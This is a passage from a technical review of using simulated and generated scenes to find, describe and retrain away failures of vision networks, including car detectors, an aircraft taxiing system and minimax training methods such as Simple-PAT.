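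If the ± figures are already standard errors, the evidence for both gains is weaker. The gain in precision would be smaller than its uncertainty of 6.9 points, and the gain in AP would be only 1.6 times its uncertainty.

On ordinary images, no score changed by more than 0.2 points. Under the first reading of the ± figures, a loss of more than about one point of AP is unlikely. This supports the claim that over-representing a class need not harm the rest, at least when the added images replace only 5% of the training set. However, all the training images and both test sets came from GTA V, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on photographs.

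Another possible explanation for the gain on overlapping cars is that the detector benefited from seeing the Scenic program's typical scenes, whether or not the cars overlapped. The new training images and the overlap test images both came from this program and always contain two cars, whereas the Matrix images can contain many.

A second experiment, in the paper's appendix, largely addresses this. Its original training set was 1,000 images from a Scenic program that placed two cars anywhere in view. Fremont and colleagues replaced 10, 20 or 30% of them with images of overlapping cars, and again averaged the results over eight runs.

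| Share replaced | Ordinary two-car images, precision / recall | Overlapping cars, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 / 95.7 | 94.6 / 82.1 |
| 10% | 95.3 / 96.2 | 93.9 / 86.9 |
| 20% | 96.5 / 96.0 | 96.2 / 89.7 |
| 30% | 96.5 / 96.5 | 96.0 / 90.1 |

Both kinds of image now had the same number of cars and came from the same tools, so the main difference was where the cars were placed. Recall on overlapping cars rose by 8 points, far more than the reported spreads of 1.4 and 1.8, and scores on ordinary images stayed about the same. This is stronger evidence for the method than the better-known Matrix experiment. The first 10% added 4.8 points of the recall gain, the next 10% added 2.8, and the last 10% added only 0.4.

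Adding the Matrix images raised precision but barely changed recall, while adding the two-car images raised recall but barely changed precision. In the two-car experiment, the first detector already had a precision of 94.6% on overlapping cars, so its main weakness was missing the hidden car. The errors that over-representation fixes seem to depend on what the original training set left out.

### From one misread car to a failure class

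Overlapping cars are obviously difficult to detect, but an engineer has to investigate less obvious failures to find out what went wrong. Fremont and colleagues trained another squeezeDet on 4,000 GTA V images from very general Scenic programs, with 1,000 each for scenes of one, two, three and four cars.

Fixing the time and weather in these programs exposes one weakness. The detector's precision was 85.7% on sunny scenes at noon but 72.8% on rainy scenes at midnight. Recall was between 92 and 95% in both. The detector found almost as many cars in the rainy midnight scenes, but reported more that were not there.

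For the main debugging experiment, they started with the image in which this detector reported three cars instead of one. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images with each. Recall stayed between 98.6% and 100%, so almost all the errors were still extra boxes.

| What varied | Precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original image) | 33.3 |
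| Car model and colour | 80.3 |
| Background | 50.5 |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3 |
| Small changes to position, direction and colour | 62.8 |
| Position, with the car still close | 53.1 |
| Car model, with the car still close | 58.6 |
| Position, with the car still close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4 |
| Position at any distance, at the same apparent angle | 58.9 |
| Position and angle | 67.5 |

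If precision rises sharply when one feature varies, that feature's original value probably contributed to the failure. By this reasoning, the car's model and colour mattered most and the background least. Further comparisons suggested that the car's angle and its closeness to the camera also mattered. Fremont and colleagues conclude that model, closeness and angle all contributed, but that the model has little effect when the car is close.

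The table supports this diagnosis only loosely. Letting the distance vary raised precision by 6.5 points, from 52.4% to 58.9%, which the paper takes as confirmation that closeness matters. Letting the model vary among close cars raised it by 5.5 points, from 53.1% to 58.6%, which the paper calls a small effect. With 150 images per program and no reported spreads, the two effects are too similar to rank. The large effect of varying model and colour also shrank once the background varied, with precision falling from 80.3% to 61.3%, so other car models were apparently easy for the detector at that spot but not everywhere.

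They still had to choose a class, and wrote one program for a car close to the camera and a narrower one for a close car seen at a shallow angle. Neither program fixed the car's model. They used each program to replace 400 of the 1,000 one-car images, or 10% of the training set. For comparison, they also tried 400 cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread image. They tested on 400 ordinary scenes from the general programs.

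| Replacement images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Altered copies of the failing image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Close cars | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

The near-copies made the detector worse, the narrow program helped a little, and the broad program helped most, which is consistent with the argument for breadth. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the detector overfitted to the near-copies, and perhaps also to the limited range of angles.

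The evidence is thin, though, because the paper doesn't give the spread between runs for these results. In the overlap experiments, precision varied between runs by 0.5 to 6.1 points. Variation at the upper end of that range could explain the whole 4.5-point gain from close cars, and the 1.1-point gain from the narrower program could be noise at either end. Recall fell slightly with every replacement, by 1.1 points with close cars. That drop could also be noise, but missing a car is usually worse for a driving system than drawing an extra box.

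The altered copies are also a weak baseline, because 400 versions of one picture add almost no variety and they replaced 400 different scenes. Fremont and colleagues did not test the method that Dreossi and colleagues propose, which would have added hundreds of different counterexamples. The experiment is good evidence against training on a single failure, but it leaves open whether a program for the class is better than a varied collection of failures. Fremont and colleagues also report no score on close cars after retraining, so the gain on ordinary scenes is the only sign that they fixed the detector's errors on that class.

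### Extracting the description from the errors

Writing nine variants by hand takes time, and the engineer may overlook the feature that matters. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automate this step in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They generate 950 scenes from a Scenic program, run squeezeDet on them and mark each scene as a success or a failure. A standard learning algorithm then looks for rules that separate the two groups by features such as distance, car model and time of day. Using both groups avoids the main flaw of error tables, which count only the failures.

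Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of algorithm. A decision tree splits all the scenes repeatedly, for example into those with a car nearer than 9 metres and those without, until each group is mostly successes or mostly failures. The anchors algorithm starts from a single scene and looks for a short list of conditions that nearly always lead to the same result in similar scenes. They pasted the resulting rules into the original program and generated 500 new images to see whether the detector failed more often.

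| Original program | Failures before adding the rule | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| A car intruding over a striped traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a T-junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging in the glare of the sun | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| A car cutting in while another crosses the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The rule for the traffic island required the car to be within 8.84 metres, to be a model called the Pranger, and to lie beyond a certain line on the map. An engineer can read such a rule and judge whether it makes sense. The rule also saves rendering time, since the original program needs about 290 scenes to produce 100 failures and the refined one needs about 115.

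These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result from four variants of the method on the same kind of test. In the fourth scenario, one variant produced a failure rate of 9.9%, slightly below the original program's rate.

A rule that predicts failures well can still be too narrow for retraining. The rule for the fourth scenario fixes the models of three cars and restricts the colours of two of them. With 14 equally likely models, only one scene in 2,744 would have the right three, even before applying the colour conditions. Images from this rule would all show nearly the same cars, whereas a broader scenario is meant to provide variety. An engineer would probably have to loosen the rule first, much as Fremont and colleagues decided not to fix the car's model.

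Another limit appeared at the T-junction, where GTA V sometimes added pedestrians near the camera even though the Scenic program did not specify them. The detector often mistook them for cars. The recorded features did not include pedestrians, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why the anchors did badly there.

They recommend the refined programs for retraining but do not report retraining a detector, so their results show only that the rules find failures. Language models may offer another way to write the programs. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models of different sizes at generating driving scenarios in Scenic for the CARLA simulator. An engineer would still have to know which failure to describe to the model, whereas the extracted rules come from the detector's own errors.

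### Retraining an aircraft's vision system

The fullest test of this approach used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. TaxiNet uses a regression network, which outputs numbers instead of boxes. From a camera image, the network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A separate controller uses the two estimates to steer.

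All the tests ran in X-Plane, a flight simulator. A Scenic program varied the plane's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The plane started up to 8 metres from the runway centreline, and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second simulation ended. It managed this in 55% of about 4,000 random runs, and left the runway in 9.1%.

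The study's diagnosis is more convincing than the one for the misread car. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, where another runway crosses, and on cloudless afternoons. The afternoon failures were puzzling because the images were bright and clear. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's shadow entered the picture after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problems disappeared. They also repeated the failing runs, giving the controller the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates. The plane then met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the network.

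They next trained new versions of the network, keeping the training set size and settings the same. Two versions used the general Scenic program, one with random sampling and the other with Halton sampling. A third used a program that concentrated on the two stretches of runway where the network did worst.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
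| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Scenes concentrated on the weak stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came before failures were over-sampled. Random scenes from a broad program cut runway departures from 9.1% to 3.9% and removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. With Halton sampling, which spreads scenes more evenly, departures fell to 0.6%. Over-sampling then reduced them to 0.5%, a difference of about four departures in 4,000 runs, which is too small to show that over-sampling helped.

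Over-sampling raised the share of runs that met the requirement from 83% to 86%. The plane did much better near the crossing, although it still tended to stray several metres from the centreline there. But along the rest of the runway, it did worse than with the other two retrained versions.

The over-representation formula may explain why. The two weak stretches, the first 400 metres and the 400 metres around the crossing, made up 40% of the starting positions in the general program and 85% in the specialised one. This is the same as replacing 75% of the general training set with images from those stretches, since 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 = 0.85. In the car experiments, Fremont and colleagues replaced between 5 and 30%. The rest of the runway fell from 60% of the training images to 15%, so the network had only a quarter as many examples of it. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training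 set might be necessary.

The study also automated the description with cross-entropy sampling, which began with the general program and shifted the starting positions toward failures. After about 1,200 runs, it placed 95% of starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, around the crossing, and most of the rest in the first 200 metres. The engineers had picked the same stretches by looking at a graph.

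Finding the weak stretches turned out to be easier than repairing them. In an appendix, Fremont and colleagues took the version trained on random scenes, added 20% more images and continued training for 20 epochs. The only difference between the three versions was where the extra images came from:

| Extra images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (before further training) | 82% |
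| More random scenes from the general program | 85% |
| Scenes from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Scenes at the runway crossing | 73% |

Unlike most of the car studies, this experiment included a comparison with the same number of ordinary new scenes, and the ordinary scenes gave better results. Training on images of the crossing even made the plane perform worse overall than before.

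The share of crossing images can't explain this result. The added scenes came from a 200-metre stretch that makes up 10% of the runway, so adding 20% more scenes raised its share to (0.10 + 0.20)/1.20 = 25%. The same stretch also made up about 25% of the specialised training set, and the network trained on that set met the requirement in 86% of runs. One difference is that the specialised network trained on the new mixture from the start, while the other had already learned from random scenes. The specialised set also covered the approaches to the crossing and the start of the runway. The study reports one figure for each network and no repeated training runs, so chance may also have played a part.

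Retraining may also do little to fix the failure at the crossing. The centreline and edge markings are obscured there, so the image contains little information about where the plane is, and more training examples can't add the missing information.

Later work on TaxiNet had more success with further training on failures. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) maps the starting positions and directions from which the plane will leave the runway, and retrains the network on images from them. Its preliminary results show an improvement on one runway, at 5 pm and one distance along the runway. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), computes such a map in about 15 hours, against an estimated 70 days to simulate a million runs one by one. The map exposed a failure that an engineer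 could easily have missed. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the plane off the runway. From the same starting position at night, the plane taxied correctly because it was too dark to see the marking.

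## Searching for hard scenes throughout training

Adding failures to the training set and sampling a broader scenario both start from a network that has finished training. An engineer finds its failures and retrains it, but the retrained network may fail on different scenes. For example, the VGG-16 classifiers that Jain and colleagues retrained generally did worse on scenes from a new search than on counterexamples to the original network.

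A detector's weak points also change within a single training run. Early on, it may miss most distant cars, but thousands of steps later it may miss only those in shadow. Images that target the first weakness are then largely wasted. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a paper on self-driving policies, makes this objection to training schemes that draw every scenario with the same fixed probability even as the policy's ability to handle each one changes. The alternative is to run the search during training, so that every batch contains scenes that are hard for the network at that moment.

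Searching during training can also reduce rendering, because every rendered image can be used for training. A separate search discards most of its images because the detector already handles them correctly.

### The largest loss instead of the average

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network is on each image. Write ℓ(θ, u) for the loss of a network with weights θ on the scene with parameters u. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over randomly drawn scenes:

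minimise over θ: the average of ℓ(θ, u) over u

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, replace the average with the maximum:

minimise over θ: the maximum of ℓ(θ, u) over u

This is called a minimax objective, and the inner maximum is the worst-case error. A detector that detects objects very well in a million scenes but fails badly in one still has a high worst-case error.

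Two older methods lie between the average and the maximum. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst fraction α of the samples. Tilted risk keeps every sample but weights it in proportion to exp(βℓ), so a larger β puts more weight on the highest-loss samples. The table shows the weight each method gives to five scenes in one batch.

| Loss on the scene | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
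|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tilted risk, β = 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tilted weights are about as concentrated as the CVaR weights. The effective sample size, a standard measure of concentration, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 2 for CVaR and 2.06 for tilted risk, so in both cases the network learns from roughly two scenes out of five.

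CVaR and tilted risk can only reweight scenes that the sampler has drawn. If a failure occurs in one random scene in a million, a training run of five million scenes will contain about five examples of it, and no weighting scheme can do much with five images. The minimax objective covers every scene the generator can produce, so it needs a search for the ones the detector fails on.

### Scenes with no right answer

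The minimax objective makes sense only if every scene is solvable, meaning the image contains enough information to work out the label. If a truck completely hides a car, the simulator still labels the car, but the image is identical to one of the truck alone.

Let *p* be the detector's confidence that there is a car behind the truck. With the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty is −ln *p* if the car is there and −ln(1 − *p*) if it isn't. If 1% of these trucks hide a car, the average loss is lowest at the correct value, *p* = 0.01. But the larger of the two penalties is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where both are 0.69. Minimax training would therefore teach the detector to report a car behind every truck with 50% confidence, however rare hidden cars are.

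The detector would also do worse on other scenes. The largest loss can never fall below 0.69, so reducing the loss on any other scene below that figure does not improve the objective. In practice, the search would keep selecting the trucks and fill the batches with them. *From Attacks to Curricula* describes the same problem in driving, where an unconstrained search for dangerous scenarios tends to produce collisions that no driver could avoid.

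One remedy is to build the condition into the generator. Nugent and Deng place objects one at a time on a grid, and their program skips any position where an object would intersect another or hide too much of it. For example, they exclude views that show only the legs of a chair, because the legs don't identify it. A visibility rule like the one Chaar and colleagues use against ghost boxes would likewise exclude hidden cars. The threshold is hard to set, because a strict rule would also remove partly hidden cars, one of the failure classes that engineers most want to fix.

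Another remedy is to search for scenes with high regret instead of high loss. Regret is the gap between the learner's performance and that of the best possible learner. A fully hidden car produces no regret, because no detector could do better than guess. Nugent and Deng point to two methods from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), PAIRED and ACCEL, that use regret because a search for high loss would create impossible tasks. Using regret for a detector would first require estimating how well the best possible detector would do on each scene.

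### Adversarial Domain Randomization

An early system of this kind grew out of domain randomization, the practice of rendering training images with random textures, lighting and objects. The hope is that a network trained on enough variety will treat real photographs as one more variation. Khirodkar and Kitani (2018), in *Adversarial Domain Randomization*, argue that uniform random settings produce many images the network already handles. They replace the uniform distribution with a policy, here a table of probabilities for the simulator's settings, and change the probabilities during training.

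Each round has three steps. The policy first draws a scene, and the network trains on it. The policy then draws a second scene, and the updated network's loss on that scene becomes the policy's reward. Finally, the program changes the policy in proportion to

(reward − baseline) × gradient of the log probability of the chosen settings

where the baseline comes from earlier rewards. If the baseline is 0.5 and a distant car produces a loss of 0.9, the update makes distant cars more likely. If a nearby car produces a loss of 0.2, the update makes nearby cars less likely. The method needs only the loss, so it works with any simulator, unlike the gradient searches of Jain and colleagues, which need a differentiable renderer.

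The paper's theory doesn't explain why hard scenes should help. It bounds the network's error in the target domain (the real images it will face) by three terms: the lowest error any network could reach there, a term for disagreement between the labels, and a distance between the generated and real images. From this, Khirodkar and Kitani show that a uniform mixture of scenes has a better bound than a single kind of scene does on average, and conclude that the uniform mixture is the best choice when nothing is known about the target. This supports ordinary domain randomization, so the case for the adversarial version depends on the experiments.

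Their detection experiment used VIRAT, a set of surveillance videos of car parks. The simulator modelled the car park and the camera. They divided the ground into 45 cells, and the policy chose whether to place a car, a person or a distracting object such as a cone in each. This required 135 probabilities, one for each type of object in each cell. Each image held between 2 and 12 objects, and the simulator drew the car models, textures and lighting at random. The reward for a cell was higher when the predicted box overlapped less with the true one.

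The detector was Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, and the test set was 50,000 real images from two scenes in the videos. The table gives AP with a required overlap of 70%.

| Synthetic training images | Uniform randomization | Adversarial randomization |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 31.4 |
| 10,000 | 32.1 | 43.8 |
| 25,000 | 43.7 | 56.0 |
| 50,000 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| 100,000 | 75.8 | 88.6 |

Unlike most of the founding work, this experiment includes a comparison with the same number of ordinary new scenes and a test on real images. The adversarial version scored 11 to 23 points higher than uniform randomization at every training set size. With 50,000 images, it did better than uniform randomization with 100,000. It also beat the 80.2 scored by a detector trained on COCO, a large general set of labelled photographs. A detector trained on real VIRAT images still did best, at 98.1.

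The policy learned to place objects far from the camera, where they look small and are often cut off or partly hidden. Surveillance cameras often film cars from a distance, so the gain may have come from making the training images more like the test images rather than from finding failures. The same policy might have made the detector worse on a test set of close-up photographs.

The comparison also doesn't show that the search had to run throughout training. To test that, an engineer could train a new detector on scenes drawn from the final probabilities, held fixed. If the new detector did just as well, the benefit would come from the choice of scenes and not from following the detector's changing weaknesses.

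In a classification experiment, the policy chose only which of 12 kinds of object to show, and the test images were photographs. When both methods could use all 152,397 synthetic images, accuracy was 28.1% with uniform training and 35.9% with the policy. The policy raised accuracy on trucks from 4% to 29%, but accuracy on trains, an easy category that it showed less often, fell from 64% to 59%.

Khirodkar and Kitani trained with a minimax objective but measured average performance on real images. Nugent and Deng instead measured worst-case performance in the same space of scenes they trained on.

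### One step of Simple-PAT

Nugent and Deng's training method, Simple-PAT, uses a search algorithm called covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). Each searcher keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the scene parameters, draws a group of scenes from it, and moves the centre towards the scenes with the largest errors. It also adjusts how widely it searches along each parameter. CMA-ES works on a similar principle to cross-entropy sampling.

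A training step goes as follows:

1. Sixteen searchers draw 14 scenes each, and the program adds 32 uniformly random scenes, which makes a batch of 256.
2. The generator renders the scenes with their labels, and the network makes a prediction for each.
3. The program passes the errors back to the searchers, which update their distributions every second step.
4. The network takes one ordinary training step on all 256 images.

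Every 40 steps, the program replaces the four lowest-scoring searchers with new ones at random points. Each searcher's total is the sum of two scores from 0 to 1, one for the worst error in its latest group and one for its distance from the nearest other searcher. A searcher with an error score of 0.9 that is at the same point as another gets 0.9 + 0 = 0.9, while one with an error score of 0.5 and a distance score of 0.6 gets 1.1 and is less likely to be replaced. Without the distance score, all 16 searchers could end up on the same failure, and the batch would consist of near-copies.

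The network changes a little at each step, so the hardest scene may be hard only briefly. Updating a searcher every second step pools two groups of scenes, which makes it less likely to focus on a failure that is about to disappear.

The search adds little computation to training, because the network has to make predictions on its training images anyway. But the generator must be fast enough to supply new images at every step. The slowest of the four generators that Nugent and Deng built renders 320 scenes a second, so the 5.12 million scenes in a training run take about 4.4 hours. Realistic driving video takes far more computation. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), rendering one scene, a 5.4-second clip from six cameras, takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. A single attack needs around sixty such renderings, or about 84 GPU-hours.

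That paper avoids this computation by searching against a stand-in for the driving planner that takes vehicle positions as input instead of images. This shortcut doesn't work for a detector, because the search has to test how well it detects objects in images.

### Fifty million attempts to find a failure

In one of Simple-PAT's four tests, the network estimates surface normals, the direction a curved surface faces at each pixel. In two segmentation tests, it marks the pixels that belong to a chair. One uses a simple room with 13 scene parameters, and the other uses a fuller room with 69. In the fourth test, the network locates the joints of a human figure. None of the tests involves drawing boxes. All the training and test images are synthetic, and each network was tested on images from the same generator that supplied its training images.

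Nugent and Deng trained five networks with each of five methods, then ran a separate search of two million scenes against each of the 25 networks, for a total of 50 million queries. They also tested every network on the worst scenes the searches found for the others. Typical error is the median over 65,536 random scenes. The table gives averages over each method's five networks, and "uniform" refers to the paper's main baseline, training with the Muon optimiser.

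| Task and unit of error | Uniform, worst | CVaR, worst | Tilted, worst | Simple-PAT, worst | Uniform, median | Simple-PAT, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface normals, degrees | 43.4 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 16.0 | 0.89 | 1.71 |
| Chairs, simple room, loss per pixel | 4.77 | 3.64 | 3.16 | 0.72 | 0.0000056 | 0.0000188 |
| Chairs, full room, loss per pixel | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.23 | 0.81 | 0.0000189 | 0.000056 |
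| Human pose, millimetres | 569 | 547 | 554 | 320 | 16.1 | 26.9 |

Simple-PAT reduced worst-case error by a geometric mean factor of 3.15 over the four tasks, compared with uniform training. The factor ranged from 1.78 for human pose to 6.64 for chairs in the simple room. On every task, each of the five Simple-PAT networks had a lower worst-case error than any network trained with another method.

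CVaR and tilted risk helped much less. On human pose, they lowered the worst-case error by less than 4% but more than doubled the median error. This favours searching for rare scenes over reweighting random ones, although the comparison is slightly uneven because CVaR learned from only 13 images in each batch of 256, while Simple-PAT learned from all 256.

On surface normals, Simple-PAT drew scenes from its most visited 1% of the parameter space 40 times as often as uniform sampling would. Nugent and Deng infer that uniform training would take 40 times as long to give the network as many examples from those regions.

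Despite this improvement, Simple-PAT did worse than uniform training on ordinary scenes. The paper reports the median error instead of the mean, and Simple-PAT's median was 1.7 to 3.4 times that of uniform training across the four tasks. The geometric mean of these ratios is about 2.4, so the median error rose by almost as large a factor as the worst-case error fell. The trade-off looks better in absolute terms. On human pose, the median error rose by about 1 centimetre, while the worst-case error fell by 25 centimetres. On the chair tasks, both methods' medians are so small that they correspond to uncertainty about only a few pixels.

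An engineer might get a better trade-off by giving the searchers less than seven-eighths of each batch. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes the adversary's power as a crucial and sensitive setting in such methods. Nugent and Deng use the same setting for all four tasks.

The worst case matters more when it occurs more often. In the simple room, the largest error of the uniformly trained networks on the 65,536 random scenes averaged 0.004, while the search found an error of 4.77, more than a thousand times as large. Simple-PAT's largest error on the random scenes was 0.030, so someone who expects only scenes like these would choose uniform training for this task. The argument for Simple-PAT is that nobody knows how often scenes that the generator rarely makes will occur in the real world, and a single bad failure may be unacceptable in a car or a surgical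 robot.

### How far to trust the worst case

A search can find a failure but can't prove that no worse one exists. In the full room, the search against each Simple-PAT network missed serious failures. Testing these networks on scenes found for other networks raised their worst-case error by a factor of 2.65, compared with at most 1.58 for the other methods. Nugent and Deng attribute this to the difficulty of searching 69 parameters. Another possible reason is that half of each test search used CMA-ES, as training did, though in a stronger form, so training may have removed the failures that CMA-ES finds most easily and left others.

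A test of SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model, shows more clearly that a search can miss the hardest scenes. In the simple room, a search of one million scenes found a worst-case loss of 2.98, but the 65,536 random scenes included one with a loss of 3.29.

The generator's design also affects how well the search works. In an early version of the chair scenes, the program computed each object's colour from its other parameters by a scrambling formula, so moving a chair slightly could change its colour completely. The error therefore changed erratically between similar scenes, and the search had no slope to follow. Against the Simple-PAT networks in the simple room, the search found a worst-case loss of 0.17, although scenes found for other networks produced a loss of 1.66 on these same networks. After Nugent and Deng made the colour rule more stable, the two losses were 0.64 and 0.72.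 Rules that keep scenes solvable can cause the same problem, because a small change in one parameter may push an object into a different valid cell.

Nugent and Deng also note that training a network on one failure can make it forget scenes it used to handle.

### A generator that learns alongside the detector

*Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* also trains an adversary against the detector. The adversary is a neural generator that adds defects to photographs of undamaged roads and is rewarded when the detector misses them.

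With that reward alone, the generator could score well by painting no defect, and the label would mark something that isn't in the image, as with the hidden car. The system has no explicit rule against this, but it has two discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. One takes the whole image as input and the other takes the patch with the defect. A patch of clean road would not resemble the real defects, so the second discriminator should penalise it.

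The test images are real photographs of roads in six countries, with labels that only the organisers of a public challenge hold. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The full system scored 63.13%, against 59.20% for a leading earlier detector with five times as many parameters. But most of this gain came from other parts of the system:

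| Version | F1 (%) | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector | 59.20 | |
| New detector, no generated images | 61.47 | 2.27 |
| With generated images | 62.52 | 1.05 |
| With a loss that makes generated images statistically closer to real ones | 62.94 | 0.42 |
| With the reward for fooling the detector | 63.13 | 0.19 |

The new detector design accounts for more than half of the improvement. Rewarding the generator for hard examples added 0.19 points, less than any other change. The paper reports only one score for each version, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

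The system also stops training the generator and detector together before the end. Once the generator has finished training, it produces a fixed set of images, and the detector trains again on these and the real photographs. The hard examples therefore target an earlier state of the detector, which is the problem joint training was meant to solve. A detector that kept training against a changing generator might have gained more than 0.19 points, or it might have lost accuracy on ordinary roads, as Simple-PAT's networks did on ordinary scenes.

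## Whether the detector learns the failure or the look of the renderer

A search program keeps any scene on which the detector fails, whatever the cause. If the detector has trouble with the way one renderer draws wet asphalt, the program collects scenes with wet asphalt, and retraining on them teaches the detector about that renderer. Adding rendered failures to a training set of photographs creates a different problem. Every rendered image then shows the object class the detector failed on, so the detector can learn to expect that class in any image that looks rendered.

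### Flaws in the image generator

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Crucial-Diff*, report failures that seem to come from the generator. Their system paints defects onto photographs of undamaged factory products, and polyps onto medical images. It uses a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into an image in many small steps. One module copies the appearance of a real defect. Another learns to paint defects that a chosen network will miss, and its main training penalty is:

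penalty = (average defect probability inside the box − average outside it)²

The probabilities come from the network under attack, and the box marks where the defect should be. If the network's average probability is 0.90 inside the box and 0.05 outside, the penalty is 0.72. The penalty is close to zero when the image contains a faint scratch that the network overlooks, but also when it contains no defect at all. When used alone, the failure-seeking module sometimes left out the defect. In other images it exaggerated noise-like texture, which the network mistook for a defect.

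Yao and colleagues therefore blend the two modules in equal parts. On real photographs of defective products, a network trained on the blended images reached a pixel-level AP of 83.6%, compared with 78.6% for the failure-seeking module alone and 77.8% for the realistic one alone. This suggests that a search for failures can produce useful training images when combined with a method that keeps them realistic.

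The blend did not remove every odd failure. In one pair of generated images, two broken bottles look almost identical, yet the network easily detected the damage in one and gave it a much lower probability in the other. Yao and colleagues attribute such cases to the weaknesses of one network and accept that this makes them less useful for others. An engineer could not name a failure class from this pair, because whatever changed the network's result is too fine to see. It may be an artifact of the generator that would not appear in any photograph.

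A simulator that varies only positions, car models and weather gives the search less freedom to exploit such patterns, but it can still have flaws. Dreossi and colleagues pointed to the unusual designs of the cars that recurred most among the detector's failures. But their generator pastes in pictures of cars, so a badly cut-out picture of an ordinary car could have recurred just as often.

### When only the failures are rendered

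The second problem can occur even if every rendered scene is a fair test. In a hypothetical example, an engineer has 10,000 photographs, 2% of which show one car partly hiding another, and adds 1,000 rendered images of overlapping cars.

| Source | Overlapping cars | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 | 9,800 |
| Rendered images | 1,000 | 0 |

A rule that predicts a hidden car in every rendered image and in no photograph would be correct on 10,800 of the 11,000 training images, or 98.2%, but would miss every hidden car in the photographs.

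A real detector could not rely on this rule alone, because it also has to place a box around the hidden car. But the rendered look can change how much evidence the detector needs before it reports one. Suppose that a strip of bumper shows behind the nearer car, and that such a strip is ten times as likely when a hidden car is there as when it isn't. The odds of a hidden car are then ten times the odds in the training images:

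- If the detector can't tell renders from photographs, the odds are 10 × 1,200/9,800 = 1.22, a probability of 55%.
- If it can tell them apart, the odds in a photograph are 10 × 200/9,800 = 0.20, a probability of 17%.
- In a rendered image, a hidden car is certain, because the training set contains no render without one.

With a confidence threshold of 50%, the added images have the intended effect only if the detector learns the failure. If it learns the look of the renderer instead, it detects the hidden car in renders but still misses it in photographs. A test set of failure scenes from the same renderer would not reveal this, since the detector would do very well on it.

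The renders might also teach the detector what a partly hidden car looks like, so that the strip of bumper raises the odds of a car by more than a factor of ten. This would help on photographs only if rendered bumpers look much like photographed ones.

Dreossi and colleagues avoided this problem by using one generator for both ordinary and failing images, so an image's look did not indicate which kind it was. An engineer building a detector for real roads will usually start with photographs, and so will face the problem.

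### The case for making images realistic first

Image translation could address both problems by making the rendered images look like photographs. A failure found in the search would then be more likely to come from the scene than from crude textures, and the network would be less likely to treat the retraining images as a separate kind of image. Engineers would still control the scene through the simulator and get labels automatically.

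The most developed version of this idea is DESIGNATE, which Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) present in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*. They tested it on segmentation networks, not detectors. For city streets, it works as follows:

1. The program chooses a position and direction for a car in AirSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft.
2. AirSim produces a segmentation map of the view from the car, in which the colour of each pixel marks a category such as road, building or car.
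3. Pix2PixHD, an image-translation network, turns the map into a picture that resembles a street photograph. It learned to do this from Cityscapes, a set of real photographs from 50 European cities, each paired with a segmentation map.
4. The network under test, DeepLabV3, labels the pixels of this picture, and the program compares its labels with AirSim's map.
5. The program scores the scene for failure and for diversity, and uses the best scenes to create new settings.

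Pix2PixHD receives only the map, so none of AirSim's textures or lighting reach the final picture. Any artifacts in it come from Pix2PixHD instead.

The failure score is the IoU for car pixels. If the network labels 4,000 car pixels correctly, misses 1,000 and wrongly adds another 1,000, the IoU is 4,000/6,000, or 0.67. The search minimizes this score, so a scene gets a 2, higher than any possible IoU, if it contains no car, if cars fill more than 40% of the pixels, or if the simulated car has left the road.

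For the diversity score, another network, ResNet-50, summarises each picture as a list of numbers. The program measures the distance *d* to the nearest picture in its archive and computes 1/(1 + *d*), so a picture at a distance of 19 scores 0.05. If the distance is below a set threshold, the score is 2. Attaoui and colleagues compare these lists rather than the pixels because turning the camera slightly can change almost every pixel without changing what the picture shows.

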